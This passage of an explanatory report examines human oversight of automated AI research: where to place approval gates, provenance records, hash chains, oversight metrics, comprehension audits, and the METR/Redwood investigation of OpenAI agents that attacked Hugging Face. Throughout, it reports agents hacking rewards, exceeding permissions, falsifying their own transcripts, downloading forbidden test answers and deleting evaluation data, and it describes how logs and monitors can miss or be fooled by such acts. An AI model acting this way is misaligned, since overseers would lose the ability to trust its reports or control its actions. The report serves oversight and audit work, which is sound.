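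| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 2 | 4.03 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 5 | 5.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality check | 3 | 5.08 |
| CoPilot | All six points from the two modes above | 7 | 7.27 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 3 | 4.86 |
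| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 5 | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% for CoPilot and 50% for Step-by-Step, counting only completed papers. Two of the CoPilot runs produced no valid paper, so across all ten topics the gap narrows to seven accepted papers against five.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than approval at every step. The experiment is weak evidence for this because no live person took part. The researchers wrote the interventions in advance and fed them to the system. Step-by-Step covered the same six stages as CoPilot and added 17 others, mostly with simple approvals. Because the approvals were scripted, fatigue can't explain why Step-by-Step did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise, but with one run per topic, luck is another plausible explanation. They also report six CoPilot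 interventions in one place and 19 in another, so it's hard to say how much human effort the better scores would require.

The results suggest that early and late interventions fix different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which made it feasible. Late guidance kept papers from claiming more than their results supported, but it couldn't supply missing evidence. Only six of the ten Post-Experiment runs produced a valid paper.

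Checks can also come too late to save much work. Of the 13 runs that produced no valid paper, 11 stopped at stage 17, where the system does not write a draft without usable results. These runs had gone wrong earlier because of missing software, data that wouldn't load or overambitious designs. A check right after the experiment would have caught many of these problems sooner.

AutoResearchClaw can also decide when to ask for help, using a feature called SmartPause that stops for a person when the system is unusually uncertain. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it, and less often where they nearly always approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends requiring human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable,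 on the grounds that approving every action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks.

Treating approval as proof of reliability is risky. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A system that learned from those approvals would stop asking for permission. Relaxing an approval requirement makes more sense when a separate check has found few faults in the approved work.

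### Tools for supervising many agents

One person can't check every intervention point for dozens of agents. The research agenda *Human-Guided Agentic Research* reports that its author and other researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents, and fail to notice when the agents hack their rewards. Several groups have built tools to help, but there is little evidence about whether people supervise better with them.

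*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool of the same name, a set of linked charts for someone with many AI-written papers to go through. One chart shows which weaknesses tend to occur together, another shows how research topics change over time, and a third plots each paper's novelty against its review score so that a person can choose which papers to read.

Pal and Mueller used charts to examine 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system that produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours of continuous operation. About three quarters of the 103 had review scores between 5 and 6, so the scores alone were little help in choosing which to read. The charts also showed that low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons and missing statistical tests.

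However, an AI reviewer produced those scores and criticisms, so the charts would omit any fault it overlooked. The measure of novelty is also crude, because it rewards papers with keywords that are rare in the collection. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that AI reviews are unreliable and that no domain experts have formally evaluated the tool. The tool works on finished papers, so it can help a person decide what to read but not when to stop a running job.

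MIT's pAI/MSc lets people intervene while agents work. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) built it to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in machine learning theory, with at most ten human "steers". A steer is a deliberate change to a run's direction, constraints or scope. They estimate that this often takes around a thousand prompts with ordinary AI tools.

People are on the loop in this system, meaning they can send instructions during a run, add files, or resume from a chosen stage. Automatic gates decide whether work moves on. For example, if a draft has a formal claim without a proof sketch, the AI reviewer can't score it above 4 out of 10, however well it reads.

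Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that these gates check whether the required pieces exist and fit together, but can't certify that the science is correct. They have not yet measured whether ten steers are enough. A fair test would also have to count the errors left in the final papers, because a person who misses an error uses fewer steers.

There is less evidence from actual users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) studied how people verify agents' work and found that they struggled with the assumptions agents had built into it. Their idea of a correct answer also changed as they went along. Showing them the agent's process was important but had shortcomings. This suggests that a dashboard should display an agent's assumptions prominently, and that a supervisor may need to revise the goal after seeing some results.

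### Three decisions about a training recipe

The developer in the earlier example wants a chat model that flatters its users less. An agent proposes adding several thousand conversations containing polite disagreement to the company's standard training recipe, which other teams also use. It plans to run 200 small experiments over two days, test the best version in a three-day training run on a larger model, and then change the shared recipe.

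A sensible plan has three gates:

- **Before the small experiments**, a person approves the evaluator, the agent's permissions and the budget. They read a sample of the test conversations, including ones in which the user is right, and make sure that the agent can't edit them.
- **Before the three-day run**, a person compares the proposed recipe with the current one line by line, reads some of the new conversations, and checks that the comparison model will get the same amount of training.
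- **Before adoption**, a person examines results on a test the agent has never received scores from, reads some of the model's answers, and confirms that the old recipe still works in case they have to go back to it.

Whether a gate saves time overall depends on a simple comparison:

expected saving = chance of a fault × chance the reviewer catches it × hours of work the fault would waste

This estimate assumes a 20% chance of a serious fault at each point, reviewers who catch half of these faults, and a four-hour delay at each of the three gates. A bad evaluator would waste all five days, or 120 hours, so the first gate saves 12 hours on average. A bad plan for the larger run would waste 72 hours, so the second gate saves 7.2 hours on average. Both gates save more time than the four hours they each add.

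By the same calculation, approving every step would take more time than it saves. Each small experiment takes about 14 minutes, so requiring approval first saves less than a minute and a half on average. Even if someone always answered in ten minutes, 200 approvals would add 33 hours and save fewer than five. The reviewer would probably also get worse at reviewing over time, as Anthropic's testers did.

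One argument for approving every step is that a single small experiment might do lasting damage, which matters more than the time approvals take. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only supposed to be taking a test. This risk is a good reason to set tight permissions at the first gate, stop any job automatically when it exceeds them, and keep an emergency stop within reach. Small experiments that need access to the internet or to other teams' data should have their own gate, and the rest can go ahead with alerts.

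Reviewing only the final result takes the least effort and would sometimes be the right choice. Zhu and colleagues' system takes about 25 minutes and costs at most $1.50 per study, so little is lost if a person rejects a study at the end. Here a late rejection would throw away five days of work, which would increase the pressure to approve. The final reviewer might also miss a problem, such as an agent deleting the medical conversations on the first night.

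The time calculation leaves out the main reason for the third gate, which is to protect the other teams. Their models would inherit any fault in the recipe and might have to be retrained. The experiments are finished by then, so a refusal can't recover what was spent on them. If only one team used the recipe and could easily switch back, a veto window of one working day might be enough.

No one has tested this arrangement on a real training recipe, and the 20% and 50% figures are assumptions. The first gate takes more time than it saves if reviewers catch fewer than about one fault in six. A developer can measure the reviewers' catch rate by planting known faults in some of the proposals and counting how many they catch.

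## Logs and records of the pipeline

Suppose nobody notices that an agent has deleted the medical conversations from the flattery test, and the company adopts the new recipe. Months later, its chat model turns out to agree with almost anyone who has misdiagnosed themselves. The company has to rely on whatever records the pipeline kept to find out how this happened.

A log lists events in order with their times, such as an edit to the test file at 1 a.m. A trace records what a single agent read, reasoned, did and received, so it can help explain why the agent made the edit. Provenance is the record of the data, code, models, prompts and approvals behind a result. Someone who doubts a score can use it to see how the score was produced.

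A pipeline can have complete logs and traces but poor provenance. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, give the example of an automatically written paper that reports a score of 87.4 when the experiment produced 84.7. A log of every model call would include the one that wrote the wrong number, but among hundreds of others. To find the mistake quickly, a reviewer needs a record that links the sentence to the exact value it relies on. Yin and colleagues also distinguish a claim's origin from its support, since an agent can accurately copy an incorrect sentence from an earlier draft.

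### The minimum record for one adopted result

When a pipeline adopts a result, it should keep at least the following:

| Record | In the flattery example | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what proposed it | The individual agent, and whoever started it | Which of several identical agents acted |
| Model and prompt versions | The model behind the agent and the instructions it received | Whether the agent followed its instructions |
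| Data and code versions | The training conversations and the training script | What the chat model learned from |
| Every run, including failures | All 200 small experiments, with settings and scores | Whether the winner was just lucky |
| The evaluator and its version | The exact test conversations and scoring program | What the score measured |
| Permissions used | The files the agent could edit, and those it did edit | Whether it could have changed the test |
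| Human approvals | Who approved the change, when, and what summary and scores they saw | Whether the approver could have noticed the problem |

Failed runs are worth keeping in the record because a pipeline that selects the highest scores also selects lucky ones. If the record holds only the winning run, it looks the same as the record of a single experiment that worked the first time.

Software can identify a version of a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash. File names aren't enough to identify versions, because "the flattery test" may refer to a different file next week.

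The version of the software that produced a number also matters. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, describe a materials laboratory that had recorded a coating's hardness as 14.1 gigapascals. Rereading the stored file later gave 8.97. The database held nothing that could show whether someone had modified the file, updated the software or selected different measurements. The same problem arises with an AI evaluator whenever a company updates the model behind it.

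*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps much of this record. It commits its plans before running the experiments, so a reader can distinguish a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. It also logs every human instruction and every call to a model, labels each claim as exploratory or not, and provides a single script that regenerates the reported numbers without AI. However, the agent keeps these records itself, in its own working directory.

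### Tracing a fault back through the records

The developer with the faulty chat model works backwards from the model. Its training record lists the version of the shared recipe used to train it. The recipe has changed nine times since the last model without the fault, and only one of those changes concerned disagreement with users. The adoption record shows that a researcher approved that change after reading a one-page summary.

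The evaluation record behind the summary shows that flattery fell by a third on "the flattery test". The run record identifies the exact training data. A search of that data finds thousands of polite disagreements about history, cooking and grammar, but none about health. According to the proposal, health is missing because the agent's prompt specified "everyday topics" and the agent decided that medicine wasn't one.

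That explains the fault but not why the test missed it. The file store has two versions of the test from that night, one with the medical conversations and one without. The evaluation record lists the test but not its version, so it doesn't show which one was run.

The missing field affects what the developer should do next. If the evaluator used the full test, the test is too weak to detect flattery about medicine and needs better questions. If it used the shortened one, every other score from that test since the edit is suspect. The developer could score the trained model on both versions and see which one gives the recorded score, but only if someone saved the model.

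When the record needed to answer a question is missing, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends calling the question undecidable and naming that record. In a constructed example, a company requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The server that records approvals has lost an hour of its log, and the agent sent one such email during that hour. An auditor will find no approval for the email but can't conclude that nobody approved it.

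Zhao also points out that refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. An auditor can show that the company broke its policy by finding one email that doesn't appear in a complete log of approvals. To show that the company followed the policy, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every email.

Good records can also help people undo damage. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that saves its state at every step. They found that it had downloaded the answers to a test of protein predictions, although they had told it not to. An AI auditor traced the predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers then restored the state from the end of round five, tightened the sandbox and ran the later rounds again.

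### What a hash chain proves

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the records since the events. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what agents may do, computes each entry's hash from its position, its contents and the previous hash. Here is a short chain with made-up hashes (real ones are much longer):

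| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent deletes 40 test conversations | 00 | 7c |
| 2 | Evaluator reports that flattery fell by a third | 7c | e1 |
| 3 | Researcher approves the change | e1 | 5a |

Suppose someone later changes "40" to "4" in the first entry. Its hash is no longer 7c, so it doesn't match the copy in the second entry. To hide this, they would have to update the second entry, which changes its hash too, and then the third. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the start will find the first mismatch.

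A person who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and rewrite every one after it, producing a new chain that looks valid. They can also delete the last few entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening agents' genetic designs, notes that an outside party can detect both kinds of tampering if it holds a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

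A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a harness, the software that runs an agent and passes messages between it and its tools. They made the harness write false records in 28 runs, and its hash chain verified all of them. The harness left out something the model had said in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half.

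A chain also doesn't prove that the record is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its tamper-evident log protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives every event.

### Who writes the record

False entries also occur outside the laboratory. Wijk and colleagues found some in about 7% of the transcripts they examined after the July 2026 incident. The ones they noticed were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Developers should therefore have records written by systems that the agents can't alter.

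Records can also be unintentionally misleading. When Dai and colleagues used one popular harness as released, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked actions that the model had tried to take. The harness had rejected these requests without recording the requests or the rejections, and the records contained no sign that anything was missing.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an independent record because it misses many alterations. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and asked AI models and people to judge them. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

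The researchers then added a second record, kept outside the harness. It covered the programs that ran, the files that changed and all traffic between the harness and the model. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept such a record.

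The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes and assumed that whoever ran the sandbox was honest. A developer that controls both records could falsify them. But the model's supplier may keep its own copies of the messages, and in this test all 708 matched the outside record exactly.

Human approvals need an independent record too. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation logged by the agent's own interface from an approval issued by a separate server for a specific action. In the flattery example, the server could record a hash of the recipe the researcher approved, so that the approval wouldn't cover a recipe the agent changed afterwards. Neither record would show whether the researcher understood the recipe.

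### Proposed records for automated research

*The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that automated research come with a "research-director bundle" of six documents. One sets out what the agents were trying to improve, their budget and when they had to stop. Others cover the agents' instructions and permissions, the search, including its failed branches, and who or what did each part of the work.

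The verification ledger separates evidence that agents produced from evidence that people have checked. It lists repeat runs, checks for leaked test data, the evaluator's settings and any unexplained discrepancies. The provenance bundle lists everything the research drew on, including test versions, retrieved documents, synthetic data and earlier models' output. A complete list matters because an agent can contaminate a result by reading the test answers while looking for ideas, even if the training data is clean.

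He and colleagues imagine a paper that claims an average gain of 1.8 points in answering questions across 12 languages, and more broadly that its method works across languages. A reader with only the paper would have to accept or doubt both claims. A reviewer with the bundle could accept the average but reject the broader claim, because nobody had rerun the tests for languages with little training data.

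Nobody has yet shown that the bundle improves reviews, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn of "governance theater", in which researchers fill in the documents without making the research more reliable. To prevent this, they recommend selective audits and clear human accountability.

Liu and colleagues describe how AutoResearchClaw, the automated paper-writing system, keeps a registry of every value its experiments produced. The agent that writes the paper can read the registry but can't change it. A program checks each number in the draft against the registry's values for the experimental condition it supposedly came from. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, it replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder. The system also looks up references in four scholarly databases and removes those it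 judges to be invented.

This prevents an agent from making up numbers, but the agent can still report meaningless ones, such as the zeros that filled one of the system's papers.

A record of who did what also requires a way to tell agents apart. In Anthropic's April experiment, a log entry that named only Claude Opus 4.6 would not have shown which of the nine agents had edited a file. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a lasting identifier for each running copy of a model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could link an agent to the one that created it, which ordinary access credentials can't do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, such schemes were still at an early stage, and it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

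### How much to keep

Storing these records takes extra space, but probably a manageable amount. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside record needed to be about as large as the records it checked, though the researchers' own way of storing it took 2.78 times as much space. Yin and colleagues suggest keeping small identifiers and hashes for most files and full details only for important claims. This saves space, but a hash can only confirm that a file is the right one, so nobody can recover the conversations that the agent deleted unless someone kept a copy.

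Deciding when to delete a record is also hard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation needs them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone, and that investigators may need to combine the logs of agents that continue one another's work. In a pipeline that trains its own successors, a fault may surface several models later, which is a good reason to keep a model's core record as long as any of its descendants is in use.

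Complete records can contain private conversations with users and trade secrets such as training methods. Leaked logs could also show attackers which agents are worth targeting. Developers can publish redacted versions and give investigators fuller ones, but readers need to be able to tell a hidden entry from a missing one. Yin and colleagues would therefore let a company hide an entry's contents but not its existence. aiAuthZ applies the same principle to deletion. Its chain covers a fingerprint of each entry's private contents, so the chain can still be verified after a company permanently erases them.

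Some records need to stay hidden from the agents, because agents could use past evaluations to learn what the evaluator rewards. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* had instructions not to read the records of earlier runs, but nothing in the system prevented it from doing so.

The hardest limit is reading time. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

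*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with the question an analysis should answer. This makes reading the logs more manageable, but works best when people already suspect what went wrong.

### Is AI work easier to audit than human work?

Chan and colleagues suggest that because AI systems produce extensive logs and written reasoning, their work is easier to audit than the same work by people. The argument goes roughly like this:

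1. Agents leave more traces of their work than people do.
2. More traces make it easier to find out what happened.
3. So AI research is easier to audit than human research.

Penkov and Shen's study of one laboratory partly supports the first premise. They checked 26 values that people had typed into the laboratory's electronic notebook. Only 13 matched the attached measurement files, four contradicted them, and nine had nothing to compare them with. One entry wrongly gave a coating's thickness as 319.4 meters. By contrast, agents using the same notebook named the source of every number they reported, but they did so in free text, so software couldn't check the links. After a redesign gave each value a structured link to its source, agents recorded 46 values, all of which passed an automatic check.

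There is also evidence that traces help people find mistakes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used an AI model to look for flaws in automated research, such as reporting only the most favorable results. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The benefit depends on how well organized the traces are. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three research systems, falsified half of them, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. With DiscoveryAgent's structured records, the auditor scored 0.965, compared with 0.268 when it had only the report. It did less well with the other two systems' records, although they contained the evidence.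 For example, it missed one inflated figure in half of its attempts because a summary only pointed to the file containing the true value.

Four human reviewers who had DiscoveryAgent's records and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors in an hour, while four who had only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups were very small, and the researchers didn't test the records without the AI auditor, so the records may account for only part of the difference.

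The argument is weaker for a whole pipeline than for a single experiment. If agents leave ten times as many traces per experiment and run a hundred times as many experiments, auditors have a thousand times as much to read. The traces may also be wrong or incomplete, as the July incident showed. People also remember things that were never logged. Months later, a developer can ask a colleague why they deleted the medical conversations, and the colleague may remember, but a new copy of the agent's model would have access only to what is in the trace.

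None of these studies had people and agents do the same research and then compared how easy it was to audit. On present evidence, a single experiment by an agent is probably easier to audit than one by a person if a system outside the agent's control kept a well-organized record of it. Most agents' work isn't yet recorded this way, if the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined are typical.

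## How the pipeline can be audited

Good records help only if someone examines them. In an audit, someone who didn't do the work systematically checks it against a standard. In a research pipeline, auditors can check the results, the process that produced them, or whether the people responsible understand them.

Suppose auditors examine the new training recipe before anyone notices that the chat model agrees with people who misdiagnose themselves. To audit the result, they rerun the flattery test. If they use the version without the medical conversations, flattery still falls by a third and the recipe passes. To audit the process, they check whether the agent kept to its permissions and whether the right person approved the recipe. The company had let the agent edit the test, and a researcher approved the recipe, so it passes again. To audit understanding, they ask the researcher which topics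 the test covers and what happens to a conversation that crashes the scoring program, and the researcher doesn't know.

Asking questions wouldn't replace the other two audits. A researcher could understand the test perfectly and still get a good score by luck, which only a rerun would reveal.

### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors know the developer's code and can start quickly, but managers who want to release a model on schedule may press them not to report bad findings. Outside auditors face less of that pressure, though they may depend on the developer for income or continued access to its models. An audit's independence depends on who pays for it, who chooses the questions, who controls the evidence and who decides what to publish.

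Bodkin and colleagues reviewed existing standards and found none that tests what staff understand. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but auditors for that standard check whether management processes exist. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. It covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the underlying code or the people who wrote it.

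In 2026, Miles Brundage and co-authors defined a demanding auditing scheme with four assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors have deep access for months. They examine the AI systems and the governance, security and safety processes, and they can interview staff about how those processes work in practice.

### Five measures of oversight

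Between audits, a company can track its oversight with numbers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, five of which bear most directly on oversight in day-to-day research:

| Metric | What the company records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, analysis or recommendation behind a decision such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Whether the decision was any good |
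| Researchers' time | How long people spend on coding, directing agents and reviewing output, as classified by software that reads their screens | How hard they think, and any thinking away from the screen |
| Retrospectives on defects | For a sample of AI-generated work, what review it had, which defects emerged, when, and how serious they were | Defects that nobody has found |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or manipulate evaluations, and how people detected them | Attempts that escaped detection |
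| AI permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and what human approval each one needs | Exceptions to the rules, and careless approvals |

The first metric depends on honest reporting by staff, who may understate how much they relied on AI. Someone also has to decide in advance which decisions count as high-stakes, and nobody would have included deleting some crashing test conversations.

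Time spent on review is easy to misread on its own, because it stays the same if a researcher reviews code for an hour a day while the agents' output triples. Reporting it with the number of lines submitted for review would make it more informative.

Retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap, but they depend on later tests to find what reviewers missed. Suppose AI-written code contains 60 serious defects one year, and later tests find half. The next year it contains 120, and the tests find a quarter. The company would count 30 defects both times. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can also mislead, because if people review the riskiest changes, reviewed work may contain more defects even though the reviews help.

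Counts of subversion incidents are also hard to interpret, since a company that watches its agents more closely will find more incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These cases show that subversion happens, but we can't tell whether it is getting worse without knowing how many agents ran and how closely anyone monitored them.

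Permission lists are fairly easy to compile because a company that uses agents has already decided what they are allowed to do. But the lists describe the rules, which agents may not be following. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity test from one another, so an accurate permission list would have shown that they couldn't communicate.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, since more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects were also rising. They acknowledge that most of the metrics show a change only after it has happened, and that outsiders may struggle to verify numbers that companies collect about themselves. Bodkin and colleagues add that no one has specified the value of any metric at which research should stop.

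Auditors can instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sandbox and count how often the company's monitors catch it. This measures how well the monitors work, but not how often AI systems would attempt sabotage unprompted. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that an outside test found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

### Comprehension audits

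A company could score well on all of these metrics even if nobody there understood the research. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

The auditors first choose a contribution, meaning a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to a training recipe or the conclusion of an experiment. A contribution can be any size and may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the runs and accepted the results is accountable for the whole contribution. Auditors can choose contributions at random, because they are important, or because a metric suggests that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

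The auditors then study the code, the experiments and the decision records without telling the contributors. If they conclude that an audit isn't worthwhile, they can drop it and write a short report explaining why, unless the contribution came up in the random sample. Otherwise, they call a meeting at short notice, limited to perhaps 90 minutes.

Contributors may use AI tools in the meeting to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. They want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so contributors have to say if an answer rests on something they learned later. The required depth depends on the subject:

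- **Deep understanding** is necessary for the design, the behavior of the software, and the process by which the team made its decisions.
- **Familiarity** is enough for the key findings and the analysis of the results.
- **Limited understanding** is acceptable for a model's internals and the root causes of its behavior, which the field as a whole can't fully explain.

The team passes, perhaps with optional recommendations, if for each important aspect at least one contributor gives adequate answers. A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a colleague who recently quit, can lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for closing it. A single critical gap is enough to fail the team.

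Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case that an AI model drafted and they edited. A team's program tries many versions of a training method and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says that the program excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win partly on filled-in scores, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every change and all the automatic tests had passed.

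In the second case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first result, but the team still passes because the engineer knew about the anomaly and could reason about its possible causes. By that standard, a researcher who knew about the deleted medical conversations and wrongly thought them unimportant could pass too. This keeps the audit focused on understanding, but someone else has to check whether the research is right.

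After a failure, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. In the flattery example, that would hold up every model trained on the new recipe, whichever team was building it. If a unit fails repeatedly or on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and has to roll back affected releases. The same pause applies if the meeting doesn't take place in time, so a team gains nothing by delaying it. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force while they wait.

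### How many audits it takes

Auditors can use the same arithmetic as reviewers who sample code changes. If a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the desired detection probability d and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

For a failure rate of 25% and a detection probability of 99%, this is (−4.605)/(−0.2877), or just over 16, so it takes 17 audits.

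| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors recognize every failure they encounter. If they recognize only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% is effectively 15%, and they need 29 audits for a 99% chance of detecting at least one failure.

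Finding a failure is also much easier than measuring how common failures are. If auditors find one failure in 17 audits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to 29%. If 16% of contributions were bad enough to fail, 17 audits in a row would still pass about one time in twenty. Estimating a rate of around 25% to within five percentage points would take nearly 290 audits.

When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors look for contributions with warning signs instead of relying on chance alone. This should find problems sooner. But the failure rate among suspicious contributions is a poor guide to the rate among the rest, so they want auditors to keep choosing some at random.

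### Cost, rehearsal and the lack of a trial

Comprehension audits take a lot of experts' time. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, and estimate that it would need roughly 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company's staff. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, so the 90 audits in the table would take two people about a year. The estimate excludes the time to train auditors and give them access. Bodkin and colleagues consider the effort well worthwhile at leading AI companies but concede that the method may be hard to extend to smaller ones.

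For the company, delayed releases could easily cost more than the meetings. The pilot wouldn't measure this, because its findings wouldn't bind anyone.

Contributors could also rehearse for the audit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time to cram, that follow-up questions expose memorized answers, and that contributors have less reason to cheat if a failure can't count against them personally. The first two replies are reasonable, but the third is weaker because a failure would still delay a release that the whole team may have spent months on. A team that expects an audit of its most important work could also start studying long before the notice arrives, but if it did so before approving the work, the audit would have achieved its purpose.

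The most serious weakness is that nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. One of their criteria for the pilot's reliability is that auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, but auditors could agree and still be wrong. If they found few gaps, that could mean that staff understand their work or that the exam misses what staff don't understand. To help distinguish these explanations, the pilot could include skilled people who hadn't worked on the contribution, without telling the auditors who they are. If those people passed as often as the real contributors, the exam would be measuring general expertise.

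Auditors face the same temptation to rely too much on AI as the people they examine. They can use AI to prepare, but they have to know enough to run the meeting and defend their grades themselves. The outside investigators of OpenAI's July incident would have struggled to meet that standard.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Wijk and colleagues, two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. On July 29, 2026, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to their behavior.

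Under the agreement, the investigators were not to examine three questions that matter at least as much for oversight: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits:

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators learned about it |
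|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more, with the full set of message-board entries arriving late on the last day | They couldn't draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, about 30% by OpenAI's later estimate |
| August 15–16 | A larger set that brought the total to about 1,300 | The set was nearly complete, and agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

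If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its report would have been based on a fraction of the evidence and missed the successful falsification.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random in the final set and had AI agents search the transcripts for who wrote each one. The agents found the writer of 99. Many transcripts lacked small pieces, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Any auditor who relies on a company for data could use a similar check if there is a second set of records to sample from.

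The investigators had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators therefore couldn't, for example, rerun the test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents would still cheat.

In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the investigators warned relying on AI could weaken their findings. The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident.

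Wijk and colleagues found that the model often uncritically took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have caught them. The evidence for bias is stronger than the evidence for lying, because they observed bias directly. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, though models from different companies share some mistakes.

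### How independent was it?

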